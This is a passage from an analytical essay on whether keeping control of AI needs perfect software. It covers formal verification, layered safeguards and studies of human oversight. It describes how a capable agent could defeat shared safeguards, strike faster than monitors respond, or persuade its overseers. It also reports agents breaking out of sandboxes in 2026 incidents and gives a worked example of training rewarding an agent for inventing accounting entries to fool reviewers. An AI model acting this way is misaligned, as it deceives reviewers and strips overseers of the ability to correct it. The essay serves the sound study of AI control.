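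People make mistakes in specifications too. Ye and colleagues reviewed all their specifications by hand, but agents still found several errors in them and in the sample code, by proving that no program could meet a specification or that the sample code broke it. A machine can detect such contradictions, but it can't detect a consistent specification that describes the wrong behavior. In the vericoding benchmark, about 9% of the specifications in a sample of successful tasks were too weak, and another 15% were poor translations of the originals.

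Even lean-zip's main theorem, that decompressing compressed data returns the original, leaves much unproven. A program that returned its data unchanged would also satisfy it. The theorem applies only to data that lean-zip has compressed, so it doesn't cover damaged or malicious files from elsewhere. De Moura relies on zlib's existing tests to show that the new version behaves like the old one.

De Moura's recommended shortcut for such cases is to write a slow but obviously correct program and prove that the fast one always gives the same answers. This works well for compression but helps less with an agent's permissions, where the program is already simple and the hard part is deciding what to permit.

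Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the blockchain platform Ethereum, published the essay *A shallow dive into formal verification* on 18 May 2026. According to CoinEx's *Vitalik*, he argues that a proof of correctness shows that different expressions of people's intent, such as the program and its specification, agree with one another. If both contain the same misunderstanding, they agree and the proof succeeds.

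Further checks can reduce this risk, but none removes it. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026), which describes security software that AI agents wrote and verified, still relies on known test cases, trials with other software and human review of the specifications. Ma and colleagues say that nothing can guarantee that a formal specification matches an intention expressed only in ordinary language.

### Proofs about the physical world

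Some researchers hope to prove both that the programs around an AI system are correct and that the system itself will be safe in the world. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) set out an approach to this in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect the world, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a proof that the AI meets the specification according to the world model. The proof may put an upper limit on the probability of harm instead of ruling harm out.

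For the bookkeeper's agent, the world model might estimate the probability that a newly listed account belongs to a fraudster, and the specification might limit the expected loss. The programme therefore directly addresses the harm that the gate's theorem left out. But the result is only as reliable as the fraud estimate, which no proof can supply.

Dickson (2024) argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that proofs are about symbols and apply to the world only as far as a model of the world is accurate. The dangers people worry about most involve things nobody can model in enough detail. To prove that a DNA synthesiser will never make anything harmful, for example, someone would need to predict what any given DNA sequence could do to a human body. Even a good model would need accurate measurements of the current state of the world, and people would have to keep inspecting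 the equipment to check that it still matched the model.

A supporter can answer that a world model could allow for a range of possibilities instead of predicting everything, and the proof could cover the worst of them. Engineers can show that a bridge will bear any load up to 40 tonnes without knowing which lorries will cross it. This approach works when people know the range, as they do for the weight of lorries. They don't know it for a system that might invent new technology or manipulate people, so Dickson seems right about the most ambitious guarantees.

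His argument has less force against proofs about software. "The gate never passes an unlisted account" is a statement about data inside a computer, and proving it requires mainly one physical assumption, that the processor works as described. Some of the programme's authors have since worked on this easier problem. Tegmark, for instance, co-wrote the vericoding benchmark, and Clark Barrett is on the steering committee of CSLib, which Lean FRO describes as a foundation for new verification work.

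### What the impossibility theorems rule out

Other critics use mathematics to argue that safety proofs for AI are impossible in principle. The oldest relevant result is Rice's theorem, from 1953. It applies to any property that concerns what a program computes and that some programs have and others lack. Rice proved that no algorithm can correctly decide, for every possible program, whether the program has such a property.

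Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021) apply the same reasoning to AI in *Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained*. They rely on Alan Turing's proof that no algorithm can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop or run for ever. A perfect harm detector would determine whether any given program would ever harm people. For any program P that does no harm itself, we could build a new program that runs P and then harms people. The new program would cause harm only if P stopped, so the detector could be used to find out whether P stops. Turing showed that no algorithm can always do this, so a perfect harm detector cannot exist. Vassilev (2026), in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, extends Gödel's incompleteness theorem to argue that AI security and alignment face similar limits.

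These theorems rule out a method that gives the right answer about *every* program, but people can still prove things about a particular program, especially one they have designed to make proof easy. It is easy to prove that the payment gate stops, because each comparison leaves one fewer entry on the list. Programmers can write a whole program using such patterns. The seL4 team, for instance, avoided features of C that would have made the proof difficult.

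A gate can also refuse any program that lacks a proof that it meets the specification. It would turn away some harmless programs because nobody had found a proof for them, but it would never pass a program that broke the specification. Rice's theorem allows such a gate, because it rules out only a gate that always answers correctly.

The theorems do matter when an agent writes its own programs. If the agent asks to pay an account, the gate can look up the account number. If it asks to run a long script it just wrote, no general method can always determine whether the script is harmful. The firm then has to require a proof with each script, limit the scripts to a simple language, or run them where they can't reach anything important.

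### What a verified core would have to contain

Buterin recommends the last of these approaches for software in general. According to MEXC's summary of his view, verifying all code is neither possible nor necessary. A small secure core should be as close to perfect as possible, while the code around it can have bugs if it runs in a sandbox with few permissions. AI-written scripts belong in this outer part.

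This fits the core claim well and counts against the strict one. Proofs might become easy enough for developers to verify very large programs, but someone would still have to specify every feature of every program. For much of a harness, such as the code that lays out its window, a specification would be long, tedious to write and of little use to anyone trying to control the agent. If the strict claim were true, people would be unable to control very capable AI for the foreseeable future. The seL4 proof gives a reason to doubt the strict claim, because it covers what the kernel does even if the programs running on it are full of bugs.

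The core claim requires much less, but probably more than the permission check alone. The promise that no payment of £500 or more goes out without a person's approval depends on a 300-line check, which would take less than a person-year to verify, even if each line took as much work as in seL4's proof. But the promise also depends on the rest of its trusted computing base, such as the kernel and the credential store, and on the approver's screen. If faulty software shows £50 when the payment is £5,000, the person's approval means very little, and an ordinary phone or browser has millions of lines of code in which such a fault could occur.

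The firm could solve this with a separate device with its own small screen and a button, like the card readers that some banks give their customers. The whole core might then be about 30,000 lines of code. Verifying it would take about 70 person-years at the rate seL4 required, or about 20 at the rate its developers expected for a second kernel. A large company could afford this even without help from AI.

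The core should also run on a different machine from the AI model. Models usually run on graphics chips, which can read and write a computer's memory directly. The seL4 proof assumes that such devices are absent or work correctly, so a fault in the chips' driver software could undo the kernel's protection. A separate machine removes this problem, but the connection between the two machines then needs the same care.

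A core like this would mainly limit what the agent can do. People also need to direct the agent and see what it is doing, and the software requirements for that are harder to specify. A proof could show that the log records every request the agent made to a tool. But nobody can yet write a specification that ensures a person reading the log will understand what the agent was trying to do.

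## Whether control can be built from imperfect software

The first main objection to the strict claim is that people can build control of AI from programs that all have bugs, just as engineers build dependable machines from parts that fail. Safeguards can back one another up, so that harm happens only if they all fail, and each added safeguard then makes harm less likely. The series formula instead assumed that people lose control if any one function fails, which is why adding parts increased the risk.

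This objection is very strong when failures are accidental, but weaker when an AI system is looking for a way past the safeguards, because the system can concentrate on any weakness they share.

### What aviation achieves with parts that fail

An airliner has thousands of parts that can break, and its software has bugs, as Boeing's did. Yet fatal airline accidents now happen roughly once in several million flights.

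The target mentioned earlier, that a catastrophic failure should happen less than about once in a billion flight hours, came from a rough calculation. Serious accidents had been happening about once in a million hours, and about a tenth of them came from faults in the aircraft's own systems. Regulators therefore wanted new aircraft to have no more than one such accident in ten million hours. They assumed that an aircraft has about 100 ways to fail catastrophically and divided this rate equally among them, which allowed each type of failure once in a billion hours.

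Few parts are that reliable on their own, so manufacturers add backups. If a pump fails once in 100,000 hours, two independent pumps fail in the same hour only about once in ten billion hours. Regulators also require that no single failure, however unlikely, can cause a catastrophe. MCAS, which relied on a single sensor, shows what can happen without that protection.

Regulators don't apply the billion-hour target to bugs in the same way as to pumps, because nobody can measure such low failure rates for software. Instead of asking for a probability, they require stricter reviews and tests for programs whose failure would be more dangerous. Aviation's record is therefore good evidence that people can depend on imperfect software, but no calculation guaranteed that record in advance.

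Aviation's safety record also comes from favourable conditions. Hazards such as weather and metal fatigue aren't deliberate attempts to exploit weak points. Aircraft mostly crash one at a time, so investigators can have the fault corrected in the others, as happened after authorities grounded the 737 MAX. An AI developer may run thousands of copies of one model, and any flaw in its weights is in every copy.

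### How much three safeguards are worth

Suppose the bookkeeper's firm has three safeguards against bad payments: the permission check, a fraud filter at the bank, and an employee who reviews each payment before the bank releases it. Each misses 1% of bad payments. If they fail independently, the probability that all three miss the same payment is

0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.000001

or one in a million. Now suppose a tenth of each safeguard's failures come from a cause that defeats all three. For example, all three might consult the same supplier records, which a fraudster has altered. Shared causes then let through 0.1% of bad payments, however many safeguards there are. Reliability engineers call this the *beta-factor model*. If each of n safeguards fails with probability p, and a share β of the failures is common to all of them, the probability that they all fail is approximately

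βp + ((1 − β)p)ⁿ

With p at 1% and β at 10%, three safeguards all fail about once in 1,000 times.

| Safeguards | All fail, if independent | All fail, if a tenth of failures are shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| 2 | 1 in 10,000 | about 1 in 925 |
| 3 | 1 in 1 million | about 1 in 1,000 |
| 4 | 1 in 100 million | about 1 in 1,000 |

Suppose a large payment company receives 100 bad requests a day. With three independent safeguards, one bad payment would get through about every 27 years. If the safeguards shared a tenth of their failures, one would get through about every ten days.

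In the second case, a third or fourth safeguard adds almost no protection. The company would do much better to remove shared causes of failure, for instance by giving the bank its own copy of the supplier records. If only one failure in 100 were shared, three safeguards would all fail about one time in 10,000.

### Knight and Leveson's 27 programs

Backups work well for hardware because parts wear out at different times. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* warns that we can't immediately conclude the same about software. Running the permission check on three computers protects the firm if one computer breaks, but all three copies have the same bug and still let through a payment of exactly £500.

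*N-version programming* is an attempt to build a reliable system from imperfect programs. Several teams write separate programs from one specification, the programs run side by side, and the system acts on the majority's answer. The method assumes that the teams make different mistakes.

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a simplified missile-defence program, which reads radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor. The students were told not to discuss the work with one another. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, so that the tests would not remove the same faults from every program. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million more tests and compared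 the answers with those of a 28th program that had already been through several million.

Individually, six of the programs never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 tests. If the failures had been independent, there would have been only about 127 such tests, based on the failure rates that Knight and Leveson published. On two tests, eight programs failed at once.

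About half of the faults the researchers found involved two or more programs. In one case, four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in pure mathematics but can go wrong on a computer that rounds its numbers. In another, more than one programmer covered only one of the two possible arrangements when determining whether three points lay on a straight line. In the researchers' preliminary analysis, every common fault affected programs from both universities, so habits shared by students at one university are unlikely to explain them. The researchers suggest that some parts of a problem are harder than others, so different people make mistakes in the same places.

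By their counts, the average program failed on about 702 of the million tests. In a group of three programs picked at random, at least two would have failed on the same test about 37 times, so a majority vote would have cut failures about nineteenfold. If the programs had failed independently, the vote would have cut failures more than 600-fold.

Knight and Leveson were careful not to overgeneralize their result. They tested one problem, most of the programmers had less than a year's experience outside their degree programs, and the programs had between 327 and 1,004 lines. (A permission check is about that size, so the limit on program size matters less here.) They advised against using N-version programming where lives were at stake until there was more evidence, but they did not conclude that it never works. Proponents of the method attacked the experiment, and Knight and Leveson responded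 in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that some critics had misstated what they did.

A firm can't easily check whether its safeguards fail independently. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming this independence for extremely reliable systems. The difficulty is the same as in testing a single program for very rare failures.

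The method has become more attractive because language models write programs cheaply. *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) notes that cost used to be a major obstacle, since N versions cost about N times as much as one, and that people have begun to experiment with generating many versions. But if one model writes all the versions, it may repeat the same mistake in each. Using different models might reduce this risk, although they are trained on much of the same public code. Adding versions also can't correct an error in the specification, so even a thousand programs that met it would all let the supplier's eleven split payments through.

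### Making a failure less harmful

Two programs can also be useful without a vote, if the system stops whenever they disagree. Knight and Leveson describe two examples. The Airbus A310 runs two programs on separate processors to control its wing flaps and slats, and disconnects the system if their outputs differ by too much for too long. Swedish railways used a pair of programs around Gothenburg, and the signals turned red when the programs' results differed.

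The bookkeeper's firm could run two separately written permission checks and release a payment only if both approve it. A payment of exactly £500 would then get through only if both programmers had made the same mistake. But the firm would also see more false alarms. If each check independently stops 1% of good payments by mistake, the pair stops nearly 2%.

This kind of design needs a safe state to fall back on when something fails. Trains can wait at a red signal, and the A310's crew had backup procedures for landing without the system. Holding a payment is usually safe too, but stopping an AI system that runs a power grid might cause the harm that stopping it was meant to prevent. An AI system is therefore easier to stop before people depend on it.

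Minimal permissions also limit the damage a failure can do. In guidance on securing AI agents, Microsoft recommends giving them access only to what they need and designing on the assumption that an attacker will get in. Suppose the agent can draw only on a separate account that receives £20,000 a month. Even if every check in the harness fails, the firm can't lose more than that account holds, provided that the bank enforces the limit and the agent can't reach any other account.

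In *Reliable Software and Security Engineering with Unreliable Tools*, Khachaturov (2026) draws on Leveson's work on accidents to teach Cambridge students that safety belongs to the system as a whole, because reliable components can still interact to cause an accident. Nobody can fully verify the AI component, so engineers should secure the structure around it. For example, a database should reject a harmful command whoever sends it. The essay *Engineering a Safer World*, by a former risk modeller at the UK government's AI Security Institute, takes the same view of safety when discussing loss of control. This is good advice, but it means people can't judge a system's safety by multiplying the failure rates of its parts unless they know how the parts interact.

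The firm can also make actions reversible. Suppose the bank holds each payment for a fixed period, during which anyone at the firm can cancel it, and staff take a day on average to notice a bad one. If they are equally likely to notice at any moment, a one-day hold lets through 37% of bad payments, a three-day hold 5%, and a week's hold about 0.1%. The same method doesn't work for a leaked document, because nobody can make the recipient forget it.

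### Switches and cables

Physical measures reduce the amount of software that control depends on. Factories often wire an emergency stop so that the machine runs only while current flows through the circuit. Pressing the button breaks the circuit and stops the machine, and so does a cut wire, which is the most common fault. A data centre can cut the power to its processors in the same way, whatever program they are running.

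A disconnected network is another example, because no wrong setting can put a computer on the internet if it has no outside cable and no radio. This would have been good protection in the misconfigured tests at Anthropic and Meta. When information must leave an isolated system, engineers can install a one-way link, with a light source at one end of an optical fibre and only a detector at the other. Commands can't travel back along it because the receiving end has no hardware to send them.

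These measures have limits. Stuxnet, a malicious program discovered in 2010, reached isolated computers at an Iranian uranium enrichment plant, probably on a removable drive. Cutting a site's power does nothing about model weights that someone has already copied elsewhere. Physical isolation suits testing and the most dangerous research much better than it suits the agents that companies sell, because an agent that pays invoices, for example, has to connect to a bank.

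### The race between detection and harm

When a safeguard fails, people may still have time to notice and stop the system. Suppose harm comes at an average rate of λ per hour, detection comes at a rate of μ per hour, and both are equally likely at every moment. The probability that harm comes first is

λ / (λ + μ)

If harm occurs on average once every 100 hours and detection once an hour, harm comes first about 1% of the time. If harm also occurs once an hour on average, it comes first half the time.

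| Average time to harm | Average time to detection | Harm comes first |
|---|---|---|
| 100 hours | 1 hour | 1% |
| 100 hours | 8 days | 66% |
| 1 hour | 1 hour | 50% |
| 1 minute | 1 hour | 98% |

OpenAI's agents had been running commands on Hugging Face's servers for eight days before the alert that led the company to stop them. At that speed, people would act too late about two times in three, even against a fairly slow danger.

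The formula also treats detection as if it stopped the system. In practice, someone has to read the alert, decide what to do and withdraw the agent's access. Microsoft describes a report that treats *revocation latency*, the time needed to cut off a compromised agent, as something to measure. If it takes a day to stop the system after detection, the 1% in the first row rises to about 22%.

Gruetzemacher (2026) argues that researchers have written a great deal about preventing loss of control but very little about what to do afterwards. His framework divides recovery planning into response, which means containing the system and neutralising the threat, and resilience, which means preparing infrastructure and institutions so that an incident is less likely to become a catastrophe.

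### Kapoor and Narayanan's four layers

The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan apply this reasoning to the incidents of 2026 in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents*. AI safety researchers mostly saw a failure of alignment, while security practitioners mostly saw companies neglecting basic precautions. Kapoor and Narayanan take a position between the two, arguing that alignment alone can't prevent such incidents and that known methods of control would have prevented the one at Hugging Face.

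The News International's *Can we really prevent an AI extinction event?* (2026) lists four layers in their approach:

- Alignment, which means continuing to improve how well an AI system's goals match what people intend.
- Control, which uses sandboxes, human oversight and live monitoring in case alignment fails.
- Downstream defence, in which the organisations that might come under attack use their own AI to find and stop attacks.
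- Resilience, which means having plans to restore infrastructure and institutions after an attack succeeds.

According to Origo, a Hungarian news site, the control layer is meant to keep a dangerous decision from automatically becoming a dangerous action. Origo says the fourth layer is needed because no security system is perfect. The proposal therefore assumes that the bug-free software required by the strict claim will not be achieved.

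If each of the four layers stopped 90% of the attacks that reached it, and the layers failed independently, only one attack in 10,000 would do lasting damage. These figures are illustrative, and nobody has measured them. But the layers differ in kind and are run by different people, so they probably share fewer weaknesses than four checks inside one harness would. *Position* (2026) makes a similar case for combining limits on what a model learns, changes to its weights, and restrictions on its inputs, outputs and actions, because each fails in its own characteristic ways.

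The layers are not fully independent, however, and safeguards in one can obstruct another. SANS, an organisation that trains security professionals, reports that Hugging Face's responders asked leading AI models to analyse material from the attack, and the models refused because their safeguards could not reliably tell a defender from an attacker. SANS passes on the advice that defenders keep a model with public weights in reserve, on computers they control.

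Kapoor and Narayanan call the control of agents an unsolved problem. They say it can keep pace with more capable agents only if people invest in research, turn the results into usable tools, and get organisations to adopt them, and they are cautiously optimistic that this will happen. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, they also acknowledge that attackers don't have to wait while organisations slowly adopt a technology, and that governments have so far been reluctant to invest in resilience. Both points make the third and fourth layers weaker today than they appear when listed.

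### Nadella's call to assume the model is compromised

On 10 October 2026, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, wrote in a long post on X, "We must assume a model is compromised and contain it from the start," as The Indian Express' *Satya Nadella's AI safety plan* (2026) reports. In the illustration above, that assumption removes the first layer, alignment, and raises the figure from one attack in 10,000 to one in 1,000. The higher figure doesn't depend on alignment, which nobody knows how to verify.

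Nadella compares powerful models to employees who might betray their organisation or fall under someone else's control. According to Financial Express' *'Insider risks': Microsoft CEO demands kill switch mechanism for advanced AI models*, he says that any capable actor with access to important systems can make mistakes or be compromised, not that models are necessarily malicious. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (2026) similarly argues that a misaligned model inside a government agency can pose the same risks as a human insider, and adds that existing programmes for detecting insiders have not yet adapted.

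His proposals follow from that assumption. An authorised person should always be able to pause or shut down a model in the middle of a task, which he compares to pulling an emergency brake. The model should be separate from the harness, and safeguards should sit outside the model. Every meaningful action should leave a record that nobody can secretly alter, so people can reconstruct what happened without relying on the model's own account. NDTV's *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella Calls For 'Emergency Brake' On Advanced AI* adds that he advises companies not to rely on a single model for critical decisions.

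The post sets out principles, but The Vanguard USA's *Nadella says AI models need an emergency brake* points out that the post announces no Microsoft product or policy and doesn't specify a technology for containment. Microsoft sells AI infrastructure to companies, so it may benefit if customers put less trust in model developers and more in the systems around the models.

Nadella's advice makes control depend on the software that contains the model rather than on the model itself. This is reasonable, because engineers can write a specification for an emergency brake but not for a model. But the ceiling claim applies to a brake that works through a program and to a tamper-proof log, so both have to be much better than ordinary software. Using several models raises Knight and Leveson's question again, because two models that learned from similar data might approve the same bad decision. Multiplying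 their error rates isn't justified without first testing how often they go wrong together.

### What an opponent does to the numbers

Defenders of the strict claim can reply that all these calculations, like the series formula, describe accidents. An opponent who has found a shared weakness can make the safeguards fail together on every attempt, even if only a tenth of their accidental failures were shared.

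The safeguards may also have much more in common than their owners realise. If the permission check, the log and the stop command all run on one operating system, an agent that takes over that system defeats all three. The developers who relied on the same testing contractor in 2026 had a similar shared weakness.

The second part of the reply is that an opponent may act too quickly for monitoring to stop it. The race formula assumes that harm is equally likely at any moment, but an opponent can choose when to act. It might do nothing suspicious for months and then do the harm within a minute. Detection at a rate of one per hour is then hardly better than none, as the last row of the table suggests. Faster monitoring helps only if a person or another program can respond in time.

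Some losses are also permanent, as Yampolskiy stresses. Resilience, the fourth layer, works only if enough of society survives to repair the harm. It can't help after human extinction, so against that risk the first three layers have to succeed every time.

This reply shows that people should not trust the one-in-a-million figure against an intelligent opponent, but not that layers are useless against one. Designers can use different hardware, suppliers and kinds of protection to work towards safeguards with no shared weakness for an opponent to exploit. For example, a bug in the harness doesn't help an agent get past a bank's limit, and no bug can reconnect a missing cable. Designers can also impose delays that an opponent's speed can't shorten, such as the three-day hold on payments, as long as the program or person that enforces the hold is out of the agent's reach.

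### How the answer changes with capability

A simple calculation shows where each side is strongest. Suppose an opponent must find a way past three safeguards that share no weakness, with the same chance of success against each.

| Chance of getting past each safeguard | Chance of getting past all three |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.1% |
| 50% | 12.5% |
| 90% | 73% |
| 99% | 97% |

Today's ordinary business agents are near the top of the table. The bookkeeper's agent makes mistakes and may exploit a fault it comes across, but it isn't good at attacking banks, its owners can turn it off, and the firm can survive the agent's worst month. The objection to the strict claim is strongest here, because imperfect safeguards with some separation between them are enough. Most of the remaining danger comes from leaving safeguards out.

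The most capable agents of 2026 found previously unknown vulnerabilities in a sandbox, so 10% is too low an estimate of their chance of defeating any single piece of ordinary software. But their developers had not set up three working safeguards, and OpenAI still stopped its agents. Kapoor and Narayanan therefore seem right that known methods would have been enough, and for systems at this level the argument for layered safeguards is still the stronger one. It depends on companies keeping the layers separate and detecting trouble in minutes instead of days.

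The reply is much stronger for a superintelligence. A system that finds flaws better than all its defenders could have a 90% or 99% chance of getting past each safeguard, and adding more of the same kind would help very little. Five safeguards at 90% each would still let it through 59% of the time. It could also act faster than people can respond and cause irreversible losses. Some optimists accept that their case depends on no such system existing. Naam (2026), in *Plural AI Can Make Us Safer*, wants many AI systems from many developers to check one another, but says he would reconsider if he believed that one model by itself could pose a material risk of extinction.

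Nobody knows at what point between today's agents and a superintelligence the advantage shifts from people to the AI. That point probably depends on more than intelligence, because a brilliant system with no network connection and no copies elsewhere has fewer ways to cause harm than a mediocre one that runs a power grid. Even in the bottom row of the table, the strict claim overstates what control requires. People would need at least one safeguard that the system cannot get past. A verified core on separate hardware could perhaps be one, even if the programs outside it had bugs.

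## Whether control is kept or lost outside the software

A second objection to the strict claim is that people mostly keep or lose control outside the software. Several of the break-ins of 2026, for example, needed no faulty code. Perfect programs can't give a model good aims, keep its overseers attentive, or stop managers from handing it more authority than they can take back. People can also keep control despite buggy programs if the model does what they want. This objection shows that control takes more than correct software, but it doesn't show that people can do without correct software, because software also affects what models learn and what overseers see.

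### Four combinations of AI and software

Suppose an AI system is either aligned or misaligned, and the programs around it either meet their specifications or don't. Real systems fall in between, but the extremes show what control depends on.

| | Correct software | Faulty software |
|---|---|---|
| Aligned AI | People keep control as long as they hold on to their authority | The AI's cooperation makes up for some faults, but not for those that cut it off from people or let outsiders in |
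| Misaligned AI | Control extends as far as the specifications do, unless people lift the limits | The AI can exploit the faults, so control depends on the safeguards it can't get past |

At the bookkeeper's firm, an aligned agent with a working permission check pays the right suppliers, waits for approval and stops when someone tells it to. The firm could still lose control through its own decisions, for instance by dismissing everyone who knows how to pay a supplier without the agent.

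If the check has the "more than 500" bug, an aligned agent that knows the firm's rule will still ask for approval of a £500 payment. Its cooperation then substitutes for the check, in the sense of the ceiling claim. But the agent can't obey a stop request that never reaches it, and its good conduct doesn't help if a criminal uses a vulnerability to send payments without involving the agent.

Now suppose training has taught the agent to clear as many invoices as possible, whether or not the firm owes the money. A correct check still holds every payment of £500 or more. The agent can get large sums out only through a gap in the specification, such as the one that let through eleven split payments, or through a person who approves payments they should refuse. Anthropic's test incidents were roughly of this kind, because the models didn't need a software bug to reach outside companies and Anthropic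 now calls their conduct misaligned.

If the check is also faulty, the same agent has a reason to use any bug it finds. The Hugging Face break-in is the closest case to this combination, and people regained control because they could still stop the runs.

### Aims that no line of code contains

A coding error can give a model bad aims, as the reversed sign did with GPT-2. But a model can also learn unwanted behaviour when the training code is correct.

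Suppose a developer trains an agent to reconcile accounts, and the agent earns 1 point whenever a reviewer accepts its work. Some accounts don't balance because records are missing. If the agent admits this, it earns h points. If it invents an entry to make the account balance, it earns 1 point when the reviewer misses the invention and nothing when the reviewer catches it. If reviewers catch a share c of inventions, inventing earns 1 − c on average, so training favours it whenever

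1 − c > h

If reviewers catch 40% of invented entries and honesty earns half a point, inventing an entry earns 0.6 points on average, more than honesty does. The scoring program recorded the reviewers' verdicts accurately, and the training program made high-scoring behaviour more likely, as intended. Nobody wrote an instruction to invent entries, so an engineer reading the code won't find one to delete.

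The engineer can change the scoring rule. If the agent loses more than a quarter of a point for each invention that reviewers catch, it scores higher by being honest. But the penalty also rewards inventions that are harder to catch. If the agent learns to make them so well that reviewers catch only 20%, the penalty has to exceed 1.5 points, six times the earlier threshold. This is one way penalties could produce the more skilful cheating that Christiano describes.

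A model's weights hold what it has learned, but nobody can yet read a large model's aims from them. Reading the training data isn't practical either. FineWeb, a public collection of text for training language models, contains roughly 11 trillion words, which would take one person about 85,000 years to read at 250 words a minute.

Retraining also gives less assurance than correcting a line of code, because a retrained agent may get through every test without inventing entries, then invent them again when a request is worded differently or a reviewer seems rushed.

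It seems fair to call the scoring rule a specification error, since it rewarded acceptance when the developer wanted accuracy. The strict claim still fails, because bug-free software can train a model to deceive its reviewers.

### Whether overseers notice

In that example, the outcome depended on how often reviewers caught the agent. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) measured something similar in *Looks Fine to Me*, with 36 people who each supervised a coding agent on six short programming tasks. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, in two it was wrong and visibly failed a set of automatic checks, and in two it was wrong but passed them. The instructions explained that the checks covered only basic functions. Participants could read the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent before they handed the work over.

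The participants fixed only 28 of the 71 hidden defects with a recorded outcome, or 39%, which is about the catch rate at which the accounting agent learns to cheat. In 34 of the 43 cases they missed, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on the others. The seven advanced programmers fixed 57% of their defects, compared with 17% for the six beginners, but experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

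When the checks failed visibly, participants readily saw that something was wrong, but they may not have stayed alert for long. They caught 12 of 24 hidden defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only one of 11 when a correct task came in between. Those 11 tasks involved only six people, so the difference is suggestive at best.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that supervising agents weakens the abilities needed to supervise them. Agents ask for approval so often that users stop paying attention to what they approve, and they produce plans and results faster than anyone can review them. People also get less practice at tasks they delegate, so they become worse at spotting mistakes. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in 1983 as an irony of automation: the more a machine does, the less prepared its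 operator is to take over. Mitchell and colleagues add that developers often train models on human feedback, so poor oversight could also affect later models. In the accounting example, a tired reviewer lowers c, which makes cheating more rewarding.

Overseers have even less chance to act when systems work quickly. The Straits Times' *Why it’s hard for humans to have the final say over AI* describes an experiment at Volvo Cars in which almost 30% of people let a semi-autonomous car drive straight into an object on the road. It also questions how much control people have over military systems that cut the time between finding a target and attacking it from hours to minutes or seconds, even if a person makes the final decision.

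*Automation bias* is the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output and discount evidence against it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an experiment in which 2,784 people used an AI's suggestions to label data. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if correcting it took extra effort, or if they had a favourable view of AI. A reviewer who can approve a payment with one click, but has to write a paragraph to refuse it, is similarly tempted to approve it.

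Some people trust AI advice too little. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people at the United States Military Academy with members of the public on an identification task, in which some received AI advice that contradicted their first answer. One group switched to a wrong recommendation in 9.0% of cases and the other in 3.9%. Both groups rejected correct advice more often than they accepted incorrect advice. This distrust protects people from wrong advice, but it could also lead them to ignore a correct warning.

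These percentages are a poor guide to any particular workplace. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) notes that most experiments on oversight use artificial checking tasks, and that researchers have only begun to study how people supervise AI in real settings.

Accidents can also become rarer while oversight becomes less attentive. Suppose an agent gets one payment in ten wrong and an alert bookkeeper catches 80% of the errors, so 2% of payments go out wrong. A better agent gets one in 100 wrong, and the bookkeeper relaxes and catches only 10% of the errors, so 0.9% go out wrong. But if the better agent turns out to be misaligned, its errors may not stay rare, and the bookkeeper has mostly stopped looking for them.

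### Overseers who listen to the AI

An attentive overseer may still ask the agent to explain itself, and the agent may be very persuasive. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with skilled human persuaders. The study, mainly from the University of Oxford and the UK government's AI Security Institute, covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people in four experiments. In three of them, participants rated their agreement with a policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text, and rated it again. A comparison group chatted about something unrelated to politics.

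In the first experiment, 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, moved opinion by 8.3 points relative to the comparison group. The AI systems moved it 4.6 points more. In the last experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. An AI raised the average donation by about 21p, and professional canvassers by about 7p.

The AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it can supply. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers held an AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. Participants were also bad at recognising false claims. Their sense that someone had lied to them had almost no correlation with the share of the persuader's claims that were inaccurate.

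Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later and found that the AI's effect on opinions had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. That is reassuring about elections, but less so about approvals. If an agent persuades a bookkeeper to release £40,000 to a fraudster, the bookkeeper's later doubts don't undo the payment.

The researchers mention that misaligned systems could try to persuade their auditors, but they didn't test this. Their participants were volunteers discussing policy or charity, whereas an auditor can consult records and may expect to be misled. A second study is closer to an auditor's situation because its questions had definite answers and the AI built up a record of being right or wrong.

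In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people answer 30 questions about subjects such as physics and probability, then discuss five of them with an adviser. In most of the experiments, the adviser was an AI instructed to argue for a particular answer. Over the first four discussions, the adviser was always right, right half the time, or always wrong. The researchers then measured how often it changed people's minds in the fifth.

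When participants learned the correct answer after each discussion, advisers with a perfect record persuaded them 67% of the time, compared with 21% for advisers that had always been wrong. Without that feedback, a perfect record gave advisers no advantage. Those with one persuaded participants 38% of the time, compared with 48% for those that had always been wrong.

Feedback didn't fully protect people either. In the first experiment, which had 123 participants, an adviser that had just been wrong four times in a row still persuaded them 61% of the time on a fifth question they felt unsure about. Participants knew roughly how often it had been wrong, but they thought honest error was about as likely an explanation as deliberate deception. An overseer who can't distinguish error from deception may correct a misaligned agent's mistakes one by one when shutting it down would be better.

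### Authority given away on purpose

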